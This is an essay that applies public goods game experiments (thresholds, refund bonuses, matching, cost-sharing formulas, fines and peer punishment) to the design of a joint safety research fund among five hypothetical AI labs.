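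In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) describe a reply by Wang and co-authors, who made players pass a quiz about the incentives before starting. By Wang's measure, only 2.5% of players in one study and 4% in another then misunderstood the game. But Strømland and colleagues point out that 74% of the players in the second study got the biologists' comprehension question wrong despite having passed the quiz. Wang's players also showed a pattern of increasing contributions when their partners were computers. These results weaken a common defence of the earlier findings, since Fischbacher and Gächter relied on a similar ten-question quiz to make sure their students understood.

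*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) reports an experiment that controlled separately whether players saw their own earnings and whether they could respond to what the others gave. Contributions fell most when players could see their earnings, with or without information about the others. More than half of the players said they were trying to make as much money as possible. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) cites Burton-Chellew and West's meta-analysis of 237 public goods games, which similarly found that the easier it is to learn that giving loses money, the faster people stop giving.

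Some results are hard to explain by confusion alone. Fischbacher and Gächter had about half of their students play the ten ordinary rounds before filling in the table, and those students filled it in no more selfishly than the rest. Andreoni's fixed groups went back to generous giving after ten rounds in which they could have learned that giving loses them money. Players who can talk to one another give far more, although talking should help them work this out too. Some conditional cooperation is probably real, but the usual estimate of 50% to 55% probably overstates it.

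The dispute most affects the forecast of how much labs will give at first. A company deciding whether to put millions of dollars into a fund will calculate what it would get back. To the extent that students give by mistake, labs will start lower, and the 40% to 60% that Ledyard reports is closer to a ceiling than a central estimate. The two explanations also call for different remedies. Conditional cooperators need to see that the others are paying, whereas players who are learning that giving loses money will stop unless the fund raises the return on giving.

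### What slows the decline without penalties

Letting players talk beforehand has one of the largest effects in the field, though in theory it should make no difference because it leaves every payoff unchanged. Ledyard describes a one-off experiment by Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee in which about 31% of players cooperated without relevant discussion and just over 70% did so with it. Isaac and Walker let four groups talk in a repeated game with a return of only 0.3, and the groups averaged more than 80%. When people can talk, repetition seems to strengthen cooperation rather than weaken it.

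Isaac and Walker later let players talk only if at least four of the six paid 10 cents. The groups still reached more than 91% of the maximum in six of the ten rounds. A joint fund could remove this cost by having an outside donor pay for the meetings and the secretariat.

Dawes and his colleague John Orbell think that discussion increases cooperation because everybody makes a promise to everybody else, or because it makes people feel part of a group. If they are right about promises, all five labs should commit at the same meeting, because collecting pledges one at a time would lose some of the benefit. The effect would probably be weaker for the labs than for students talking face to face, because competing companies with their lawyers present can't talk nearly as freely.

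**Feedback on contributions.** Jane Sell and Rick Wilson tested a much thinner kind of communication with groups of six and a return of 0.3. Players in some groups could announce what they intended to give, and players in some groups learned what the others had given in earlier rounds. Ledyard gives the average contributions:

| | Past contributions hidden | Past contributions shown |
|---|---|---|
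| No announcements | 60% | 46% |
| Announcements | 34% | 59% |

Announcements that nobody could check lowered contributions. When players could check them, announcements predicted contributions better, with a correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.10. Surprisingly, the figure was 60% for groups that had neither announcements nor a way to check what others gave, and Ledyard admits he doesn't know what to make of it. Conditional cooperation may be one reason, because people who can't see others holding back can't respond by giving less themselves.

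Prompt feedback isn't enough by itself, because a bare list of payments may show a fund's members how little the others are giving. The fund would do better to publish each payment next to the matching pledge, soon enough for a lab that is behind to pay before the next round of decisions. Feedback on earnings is riskier still, because giving fell sharply when players could see their own earnings. A fund can't stop a lab from calculating its own return, but it can make sure the lab also hears about the tools and findings that the money paid for.

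Naming the members without saying what they paid can also lower contributions. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* (2025) reports a one-round experiment in Namibian villages. Groups of four played for real money, the experimenter doubled the pot, and individual contributions stayed confidential. People who knew which neighbours were in their group gave less than people who didn't. A fund that advertises its members' names but hides their payments would repeat the arrangement that drew smaller contributions, though villagers who know each other differ from rival companies in many ways.

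An experiment by Gächter and co-authors gives little support for the idea that one lab could start the fund with a large gift and shame the rest into following. In the experiment, one player contributed before another. The second movers were willing to punish a first mover who tried to free ride, but unwilling to reward one who contributed. A lab that leads with a large gift may therefore get nothing in return, though it would still do harm by holding back.

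A lab that wants to give first could protect itself by making part of its contribution conditional on what the others give. The organiser should find out privately whether the largest lab will pay before asking it to go first in public.

**Choosing partners.** In a review of this research, Gächter (2007) calls voluntary cooperation fragile unless people can talk, punish or be grouped with like-minded others. Conditional cooperators give when others give and stop when they meet free riders. Separating them from free riders should therefore help sustain cooperation, even if nobody's character changes.

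In the five-lab example, the four contributors could form a separate fund and compare their contributions only with one another's. They would then give 48 in the second year instead of 36, and 24.6 in the fifth instead of 7.8. This works only if they can ignore the fifth lab, which would still use everything they publish. Requiring a minimum contribution for membership would help them compare themselves only with other contributors.

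Sorting works much better when the four labs can also keep the results to themselves. The fifth lab then earns 100 by staying out, or 160 if it joins and all five give 60. If the research is published, the fifth lab earns 196 in the first year by staying out, so closing the membership gives it no reason to pay.

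## Choosing the payment rule: thresholds, refunds, matching and shares

In the examples so far, each unit given buys the same amount of research, so no single contribution determines whether the research goes ahead. A fund can change this by collecting for one project at a fixed price and going ahead only if the pledges cover it. Economists call that price the threshold, or provision point. With a threshold, contributing can be the best choice even for a lab that cares only about its own earnings.

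### One facility and two stable outcomes

Suppose a shared test facility costs 150 units and is worth 60 to each of the five labs. Each lab's return is still 0.4 per unit, as before, but now the labs get nothing unless contributions reach 150. If the other four labs have pledged 120, the fifth can contribute the last 30 and get a facility worth 60 to it, a net gain of 30. If the others have pledged only 60, the fifth would have to contribute 90 for the same facility, so it keeps its money.

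Every lab giving 30 is a stable outcome, because a lab that gives less loses the facility and a lab that gives more gets nothing for the extra. Every lab giving nothing is also stable, because no lab gains by paying for the whole facility alone. The labs all prefer the first outcome, but they may disagree about how to split the cost. Any split that adds up to 150 is stable if no lab pays more than 60, so three labs could pay 50 each while the other two pay nothing.

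The conditions in Alberti and Cartwright (2010), *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, imply that pledges can also stall below the target. Suppose the fund returns all pledges if it misses the target, and each lab has pledged 22, for a total of 110. A lab that wanted to close the gap alone would have to raise its pledge to 62, which is more than the facility is worth to it, so the campaign stalls with 73% of the money promised.

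All of this depends on the labs believing that the organiser will enforce the threshold. If they suspect that the organiser would build a slightly smaller facility for 120, they no longer need to contribute the last 30 to get one.

### How often groups reach the target

Groups in experiments typically reach the threshold 40% to 60% of the time, according to a meta-analysis by Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks (2000) that Alberti and Cartwright cite. In several experiments that closely resemble the facility, groups of five players had 55 tokens each and a target of 125. Every player received 50 tokens if the group met the target, so the good was worth twice its cost, as with the facility. Five earlier sets of groups succeeded 44% to 63% of the time, and Alberti and Cartwright's own groups succeeded 50% of the time.

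Croson and Marks call the ratio of a good's total value to its cost the step return. In their experiment, groups met the funding target 33% of the time when the step return was 1.2, 59% when it was 2 and 63% when it was 3. In later experiments with a lower funding target, the success rate rose more between the higher step returns, from 54% at 2 to 79% at just under 3. A project that is barely worth its cost is therefore a poor choice for a fund's first campaign, even if every lab would gain a little from it.

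Alberti and Cartwright also varied how much of each player's budget an equal share would take. Groups succeeded 70% of the time when the share was 10 tokens out of 55, 50% when it was 25, and 71% when it was 50. Players gain little by free riding when the share is small, and they have little chance to free ride when it is very large, because the others can't cover a missing contribution. Free riding is a bigger problem when the share is large enough to be worth avoiding and the others could make up the difference. This pattern is tentative because each version had only four or five groups. An equal share of the facility would take 30 of each lab's 100 units. In the closest version, where the share was 25 out of 70, groups succeeded 60% of the time.

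### Refunds and surplus money

In 1995 the Niagara Mohawk Power Company in New York asked customers to pay a monthly fee for a green energy project, and promised to return the money if too few joined. Campaigns can combine a refund like this with a rebate rule, which sets out what happens to any surplus.

Refunds remove the fear of paying for something that never gets built, but not the temptation to let others pay. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman (1989) showed that refunds could, in theory, still be enough to get a project funded. If players avoid any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, and allow for a small chance that others make mistakes, the only stable outcomes are those in which contributions exactly meet the target.

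Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people behave this way. In Bagnoli and McKee (1991), groups of five contributed exactly the target amount 54% of the time. In comparable sessions run by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989), the figure was 3%. Bagnoli and McKee's players lost any surplus, while the other experiment used it to provide more of the good. Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, suspected that this difference was the main cause of the gap. They tested three rebate rules on 12 groups of five, each playing 25 rounds with the 125-token target and a full refund after any failure.

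| Use of the surplus | Target met | Average total given | Standard deviation of totals | Target hit exactly | Choices of the equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 63% | 124.5 | 4.0 | 34% | 51% |
| Returned in proportion to gifts | 59% | 124.9 | 12.7 | 7% | 28% |
| Spent on more of the good | 69% | 138.2 | 25.9 | 3% | 7% |

Success rates don't differ significantly between the rebate rules, so a fund can choose one on other grounds. Spending the surplus raised about 11% more money, but the totals varied widely from round to round. Players settled on equal shares much more often when the surplus was discarded. No real fund would discard money to get this effect, but it could ask for exact shares and refuse anything extra.

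Returning the surplus proportionally could also help a fund learn which projects its members value. *Rebate Rules in Threshold Public Good Provision* (Spencer, Swallow and colleagues, 2009) compared several rules, including lotteries that gave the whole surplus to one player. Only the proportional rebate led both groups and individuals to offer about what the good was worth to them.

In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) ran 45 sessions with groups of ten, giving each player 10 tokens per round. Refunds made no clear difference when the target was 25 tokens, a quarter of the group's tokens. In the last five rounds, they raised the average group total by about 24 tokens when the target was 50 and by about 60 when it was 75.

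A refund can keep people contributing without ensuring that the group meets its target. Two sessions had a target of 50 tokens and a low reward of 7.5 tokens per player. Without a refund, the group was giving almost nothing by the last five rounds and never met the target. With one, the average total in those rounds was 49.2 tokens, but the group met the target in only seven of 25 rounds. People kept contributing because they lost nothing if the group fell short, but they also kept trying to give slightly less than their share. When the reward was 30 tokens, a group with a refund met the target in 15 of 25 rounds.

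Cadsby and Maynes also found that groups did better when players could give any amount than when they had to give all 10 tokens or none. An all-or-nothing rule makes an equal split impossible when the target is half the group's money. A fund should therefore set its fee at each lab's share of the actual cost.

Research is often useful even if the project falls short of its target. Half a test suite, for example, can still catch some problems. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, tested a game in which every contribution earned a return, and a higher one if the group met the threshold. Almost all groups met it, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. Optional refunds chosen after a failure did relatively poorly. For a project like the facility, which is useless until finished, the fund should make refunds automatic and hold the money in a separate account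 until contributions reach the target.

### Paying labs for a failed pledge

An ordinary refund leaves a lab no better off for having pledged to a campaign that fails. If signing has even a small cost, such as legal fees, a lab that expects the others to refuse will refuse too. An assurance contract collects money only if enough people sign. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed a "dominant" version that also pays those who signed if the campaign misses its target. This payment, now usually called a refund bonus, can make signing the best choice whatever the others do.

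Suppose a foundation offers the five labs such a contract for the facility. If all five sign, each pays 30 and the foundation builds it. If any lab refuses, each lab that signed receives 5. A single lab's gains are then:

| | The other four all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It signs | 30 | 5 |
| It refuses | 0 | 0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so a lab no longer needs to predict what its rivals will do. If every lab signs, the foundation pays no bonus.

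The guarantee no longer holds if the facility can go ahead with only four labs signing and paying 37.5 each. A lab that expects the other four to sign does better by refusing, because it gets a facility worth 60 for nothing. Tabarrok shows that in the stable outcome, exactly four labs sign, so the facility is still built but one lab uses it without paying. If the fund can keep non-members out of the facility, signing is again the best choice, however many signatures the contract requires.

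The foundation also needs to know roughly what the facility is worth to each lab, because a lab that values it at 20 won't agree to pay 30. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people know only their own values, which are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. A profit-seeking sponsor facing a large group of them would choose terms that succeed only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, argues that these contracts usually can't raise much money because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Five known companies are easier to assess than thousands of strangers, but each has a reason to understate how much it values the facility.

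Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, studied bonuses that are paid if a campaign fails and are proportional to each pledge. In theory, the group always funds the good if the total bonus is no more than the good's net value (its value minus its cost). The facility's net value is 150, and a 20% bonus on pledges just short of the target would come to about 30, so it easily meets this condition. The labs would also lose far more than they gained if they agreed to let the campaign fail and collect the bonuses. Cason and Zubrickas found that players responded broadly as predicted, with some systematic deviations.

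Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, ran a test closer to a real campaign. Ten players had two minutes to pledge towards a target of 300, and could see the running total and each new pledge. The good was worth between 20 and 100 to each player, who knew only their own value. If a campaign failed, players got all their pledges back. Some campaigns also added a 20% bonus to every refunded pledge, and others added it only to those made in the first minute.

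| Bonus after a failed campaign | Campaigns that met the target | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The two kinds of bonus did not produce significantly different success rates, but the early bonus was cheaper. A failed campaign would have cost a sponsor about 40 on average with the early bonus and 54 with the bonus available at any time. When players could earn a bonus at any time, many waited until the final seconds, and some campaigns failed because the last pledges left them short of the target. With the early bonus, campaigns had raised an average of 234 of the 300 by halfway, compared with about 165 under the other two arrangements. Players mostly kept giving after the early bonus ended. If the labs ran a campaign longer than a month, a foundation could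 pay the bonus only on pledges made in the first month.

Offering a bonus may itself attract support. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which a deal needed several owners to sell and those who held out could earn more. The last lab to join a fund is in a position close to that of these holdouts. In the second half of the sessions, groups with a bonus reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often as groups without one.

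Tabarrok says in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that refund bonuses work in laboratory tests. He invented the mechanism and helped run some of the tests, so trials by other researchers would be valuable, especially trials with companies. The results so far justify trying a bonus on one facility, where a sponsor would risk about 30 units to raise 150.

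### Starting only when enough labs join

An agreement can apply the same principle to membership and take effect only once a minimum number of labs have signed. In the original five-lab game, suppose every member must put its whole budget of 100 into the pot. If the minimum is three and exactly three sign, each member earns 120 and each outsider earns 220. No member gains by leaving, because the agreement would collapse and the lab that left would earn only 100. But a fourth lab wouldn't join, because its earnings would fall from 220 to 160.

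A minimum of five gives the best result if it works, because all five labs contribute and earn 200. If any lab refuses, they all go back to 100. Tabarrok calls the outcome in which all five contribute weak, because one mistaken or stubborn refusal is enough to stop the project.

If the labs know that a minimum of five will drop to four when one refuses, each can refuse and hope to earn 260 as the only outsider. Even without an announced fallback, a reluctant lab may not believe that the scheme would stop, because the other four would earn 160 by going ahead and only 100 by giving up. An organiser who wants all five needs to make the rule hard to change, for instance by having an outside donor withdraw its own money unless every lab signs. Otherwise the organiser may do better to settle for three or four members and look for benefits that can be reserved for them.

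*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies a minimum of this kind to AI developers. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. The promise binds a company only if all its competitors have signed, so a company can join without fear of being the only one to give its profits away. It only has to compare everyone joining with nobody joining. In their model, companies gain from joining in a wide range of conditions, and more often when the competition is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company might break the promise after a windfall, when it could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A safety fund that collects the money at the start is less exposed to this problem.

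### When the target is to avoid a disaster

Some thresholds are the amount a group must raise to avoid a loss. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and co-authors gave €40 to each student in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, students could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and the group needed €120 in total. Students didn't get their contributions back. If the group reached the target, they kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they all risked losing their remaining money.

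Each student's equal share was half of the €40. If everyone gave that much, each student was certain to keep the other €20. The third column shows the expected earnings if nobody contributed.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Each keeps if all give €20 | Each expects to keep if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
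| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, students who cared only about money were right not to pay. At 90%, they had a great deal to gain by reaching the target, but half the groups still failed. The loss that a lab itself expects to suffer would therefore affect how much it gives. A company that thinks most of the harm from an accident would fall on the public is closer to the 10% case, even if the total harm would be enormous.

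*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) compared groups that knew how much they had to contribute to avoid a disaster with groups that knew only the range in which that threshold lay. Groups that knew the threshold usually contributed enough to avoid the disaster, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference.

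Suppose the facility is worth 60 units to each lab and could cost anything from 100 to 200 units, with every amount equally likely, and the labs have to pay before they learn the cost. Within that range, each extra unit contributed raises the chance of success by one percentage point. That is worth 0.6 units to the lab that gives it, so the lab loses 0.4 and the original dilemma returns. If the range is only 125 to 175, each extra unit within it raises the chance by two percentage points and is worth 1.2, so a lab can gain by giving. The dividing line in this example is a range of 60 units, the same as the facility's value to one lab. Barrett and Dannenberg reported in 2014 that players' behaviour differed sharply on either side of such a line.

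Nobody knows how much research would make advanced AI safe, or whether any amount of money would be enough. A fund that asks labs to contribute "until AI is safe" therefore sets a threshold that could fall anywhere in a very wide range, which gives them little reason to pay. It would do better to divide its programme into projects with firm prices, such as a test facility or a two-year maintenance contract for a tool, and set a funding target for each. The organiser should state that meeting these targets doesn't guarantee safety, because labs may otherwise assume they have done enough once they have paid.

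### Matching money

A donor can raise a lab's return by adding money to each contribution. If a foundation in the basic five-lab game adds 1.5 units for every unit from a lab, the lab's return rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so the lab breaks even. A slightly higher match makes giving everything the best choice. But the foundation would have to put in at least 750 units to draw 500 from the labs.

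A smaller match could still have some effect, because people in experiments give even when giving is unprofitable. Isaac, Walker and Thomas's groups of four gave three times as much when the return was 2.5 times as high, which is the increase a match of 1.5 to one would produce. However, a higher return made no difference to people who gave only once, so a match that lasts several years is probably better than a one-off offer. A match also risks crowding out money that labs would have given anyway.

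Matching is much cheaper for a project with a threshold. If the foundation offers the first 50 units towards the facility, the labs have to pay only 100, or 20 each. Each lab's gain rises from 30 to 40, and the facility is worth three times what the labs pay in total. The foundation should make its 50 conditional on the labs' 100, because an unconditional grant would leave the foundation with an unfinished facility if the labs didn't pay.

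Labs can also match one another without an outside donor. Suppose one lab will give all 100 of its units if each of the other four adds 40. The pot holds 260 and pays every lab 104, so the first lab ends with 104 and each of the others with 164. If one of the four pulled out, the pot would hold only 220 and the first lab would end with 88, so it would withdraw its offer. Each of the four therefore has a strong reason to keep its promise. The first lab gains only 4 units, though, and would probably ask for a better match or for another lab to take its place the following year.

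### Dividing the bill among unequal labs

Equal shares are easy to agree on when the players are equal. In 2001, Croson and Marks suggested contributions to groups of equal players, but the suggestions had little effect on how often the groups succeeded, perhaps because the equal split was already obvious. Real labs differ widely in revenue, computing power and how much they would use a shared facility.

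In *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, Buckley and Croson (2006) gave some players larger budgets than others. The poorer players contributed about as many tokens as the richer ones, and so a larger share of their budgets. This suggests that a fund can't rely on large labs to give more voluntarily. If it wants them to pay more, its rules need to require it.

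Inequality doesn't always hurt cooperation. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser et al., 2019) varied both the players' budgets and how productive their contributions were. Extreme inequality made cooperation impossible, but groups did best when the more productive players had larger budgets. Cooperation broke down quickly when the less productive players had most of the money. A wealthy lab with few safety researchers may therefore contribute more usefully in cash than in staff time, and the fund can spend that cash at the lab that does the best work.

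**Three formulas for one facility.** Five invented labs, A to E, have to raise the 150 units. The facility is again worth 300 to them in total, but some labs now value it more than others. Lab A belongs to a conglomerate with 80% of the five companies' revenue, and Lab C uses 45% of their computing power. Labs D and E are small. The last column averages the three formulas, and bold marks a bill larger than the facility's value to that lab.

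| Lab | Value of the facility | Equal shares | By revenue | By computing power | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | **120** | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 7.5 | **67.5** | 35 |
| D | 35 | 30 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| E | 25 | **30** | 1.5 | 3 | 11.5 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Under each simple formula, one lab would have to pay more than it would gain. With equal shares, Lab E refuses to pay. If the other four then split the bill, each owes 37.5, which is more than the facility is worth to Lab D, so Lab D also refuses. Labs A, B and C still gain by paying 50 each, and the two small labs use the facility for free if the fund can't keep them out. The richest lab drops out if shares are based on revenue, as does the lab with the most computers if they are based on computing power.

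The average works for all five labs in this example, but wouldn't in every case. A fund could instead charge each lab half of what the facility is worth to it, which would always cover a project worth twice its cost. But those values are hard to find out, because labs have a reason to understate them. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954, in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution, that people do better by pretending to want a public good less than they do. Revenue and computing power are imperfect substitutes for the labs' values, but an auditor can check them.

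Basing shares on AI revenue alone would lower Lab A's bill if most of its parent company's income comes from other products, and would let a new lab with powerful models and few customers pay almost nothing. Computing power probably tracks the risks from a lab's models more closely, but charging for it makes each extra training run more expensive and gives labs a reason to under-report. The fund can reduce these problems by fixing the shares for several years, using figures from before the scheme began. It should also cap each lab's bill and decide in advance how the others will cover any amount above the cap.

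## Choosing the sanction for members who do not pay

A lab can agree to a fair bill and then not pay it. In the basic five-lab game, a lab gains 0.6 for every unit it withholds. A sanction has to cancel that gain without costing the members more than the unpaid money was worth.

### How large a fine needs to be

If the fund always notices a missing payment, any fine above 0.6 per unit makes paying the better choice. If it notices only half of them, the fine has to exceed 1.2, because a lab that withholds expects to pay the fine only half the time. In general:

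fine per unit withheld > (1 − *m*) ÷ chance of detection

The chance of detecting a shortfall depends largely on what the labs contribute. A bank statement shows whether cash has arrived, but the fund may never learn whether two engineers on loan spent the month on shared work. If only one in four such shortfalls is detected, the fine has to exceed 2.4 per unit, which few companies would accept. The fund can therefore keep fines small by asking for cash.

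Mistaken fines also raise the fine needed to deter default. Suppose the fund detects half of all defaults but also records 10% of honest payments as missing. Paying then lowers a lab's chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times the missing payment. At that level, a lab that always paid its full 100 units would still lose an average of 15 units a year to mistaken fines.

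Where the fines go also matters. If they go into the common pot, the fined lab gets back 0.4 of each unit it pays, so a fine that is certain to be imposed must exceed 1 per unit withheld, instead of 0.6, to deter withholding. If they go to the other four labs, the fined lab gets nothing back, but its rivals profit from finding it at fault.

Finally, a lab can leave the fund. When the research is public and the other four labs keep paying, a lab that leaves earns 260 units a year instead of 200, so it would rather leave than pay a fine of 70. To discourage this, the fund can take a deposit at the start and keep it if the lab leaves early. In a five-year agreement with dues of 100 a year, a lab gains 60 a year by leaving, so the deposit would have to exceed 300, or three years of a lab's whole safety budget. With dues of 20 a year, a lab gains only 12 a year by leaving, so a deposit of just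 over 60 is enough.

### When players can fine one another

In most experiments there is no fund to collect fines. The players punish one another, and pay to do it.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round and a marginal return of 0.4. The students played ten ordinary rounds and ten in which they also saw what each member had given and could then assign up to ten punishment points to anyone in the group. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten cost 30. A player who cares only about money would not buy points in the last round and, by backward induction, would not buy them in any earlier round either.

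| | Average gift without punishment | Average gift with punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same players gave nothing in the last round without it. Giving rose as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and fell as soon as they removed it, so the threat alone had a large effect.

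The punishment was heavy enough to make free riding less profitable than contributing. In the fixed groups, players who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. If the other three players give 17 tokens each, a player who gives nothing earns 40.4 tokens, then loses about 68% of them to punishment and keeps about 13. The same player would have earned 30.2 by giving 17.

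### Whether punishment pays for itself

Each punishment takes money from both the punisher and the punished, so a group can give more and still end up poorer. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that ten rounds were too few for the benefits to show. They had 207 people play in groups of three for either ten or 50 rounds, as Yong (2008) explains in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*. A player could spend one token to take three from somebody else.

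In the ten-round games, players who could punish gave 3.6 tokens more per round than those who couldn't, but earned 4.7 fewer. In the 50-round games they gave 9.6 tokens more, and by the end they were earning about 3 more per round. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a University of Nottingham press release, the threat of a penalty was usually enough to keep players contributing in the long games, so they rarely had to punish anyone. Earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth round, when some players kept punishing although it could no longer change anyone's behaviour.

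If a round is a budget year, ten rounds take a decade, which makes that result less encouraging for labs. Quarterly payments would give members more chances to learn that the fund enforces its rules, though nobody has shown that companies learn as much per round as students do.

In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied only how much damage each punishment token did. Groups of four played ten rounds with a marginal return of 0.4.

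| Tokens removed per token spent | Giving over the ten rounds | When total earnings overtook those of groups without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fell | Never |
| 2 | Roughly constant | Last two rounds |
| 3 | Rose | Round seven |
| 4 | Rose | Round four |

There were only six groups for each punishment strength, but the pattern is consistent. Weak punishment cost the groups money and didn't stop the decline in giving.

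### The largest test so far

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 people and matched each version with punishment to an otherwise identical one without it. They used a first wave of experiments to find patterns and a second, registered in advance, to test them.

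Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' budgets in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second, but it lowered average earnings. On a scale where 0 means that nobody gives and 1 means that everybody gives everything, earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop was not quite statistically significant. The effect on earnings varied greatly between versions of the game. In the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

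Whether players could talk predicted the outcome far better than any other feature of the game. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled that information, their statistical model's error rose by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. This is hard to reconcile with the 50-round experiment, in which players could not chat, although none of the new games lasted more than 30 rounds.

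Knowing the cost and strength of punishment barely improved the model's predictions, which seems to contradict Nikiforakis and Normann. One possible reason is that players in the new games gave 73% of their budgets even without punishment, so a harsher penalty could not raise contributions much. Alsobay and colleagues also say their model may have picked up quirks in the first wave's data. I hesitate to conclude that a fund can set its fine at any level, because neither experiment tested fines that follow a fixed rule.

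The second-ranked feature was the default. Punishment worked better when the money started in the common pot and players could withdraw part of it. When they could only withdraw all or nothing, starting the money in the pot made punishment less effective. A fund could copy the better arrangement by collecting each lab's dues automatically and letting the lab apply for a partial refund.

Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the second wave. None of them did better than the model, and the academics did no better than the public. A designer who feels sure that a penalty will work should probably try it on one small project before writing it into a ten-year agreement.

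Older studies may also overstate how well punishment works. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, describes a meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange that covered 18 societies and found signs that journals had favoured studies with positive results. The meta-analysis also found that punishment raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones.

### Punishing members who did pay

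For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, a player could spend one token to take three away from another player. Average contributions in Boston were 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18.0 with it, and in Nottingham they were 6.9 and 15.0. Contributions were slightly lower with punishment in Athens (6.4 without, 5.7 with) and Riyadh (7.6 without, 6.9 with). Punishment made no significant difference to contributions in five of the 16 cities.

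The main reason was that some players punished people who had given at least as much as they had themselves. This happened in every city, but in some, players punished generous members as harshly as free riders. People gave less in cities where this punishment was more common, with a correlation of −0.90. Revenge probably explains much of it, since players who had lost money to punishment in one round were more likely to punish contributors in the next. Punishing contributors was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging.

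Herrmann and colleagues mention another motive for punishment, which is to finish ahead of the other players. Punishment costs the punisher less than the target, so a player with this motive can gain by punishing anyone. This matters for competing companies, because a rule that lets one lab impose losses on another would also let it harm a competitor that has paid in full.

Honest mistakes can do similar damage. In Ambrus and Greiner's *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, groups of three played 50 rounds in which each player gave all 20 tokens or none. In half of the versions, there was a 10% chance that the public record showed a gift as missing. Players' average earnings per round, after the costs of punishment, were:

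| | No punishment | One token removes 3 | One token removes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records always correct | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| 10% of gifts recorded as missing | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

Ambrus and Greiner call the drop from 22.0 to 19.1 significant, although their rank test of the group averages doesn't confirm it. Players who gave but lost money to punishment anyway were less likely to give in the next round. The severe penalty kept contributions high despite the errors, but left players only slightly better off than those who couldn't punish.

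A joint fund can avoid most of this by checking with the lab before announcing that a payment is missing. For contributions that are hard to value, such as staff time, the fund should hear the lab's side before fining it.

### Retaliation

Punishers were anonymous in most of these experiments, so their targets couldn't retaliate against them. In a group of five labs, a sanctioned lab would usually know who had acted against it.

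Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a step in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish that person in return. In groups that changed every round, players retaliated against a quarter of punishments, and more than half of those retaliations matched the original penalty exactly. In the last round, players gave 3.1 tokens on average, compared with 1.8 when there was no punishment and 9.3 in a session where they could punish but not retaliate. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), concludes that the prospect of revenge made cooperators less willing to punish free riders, and that groups earned less than they would have without punishment.

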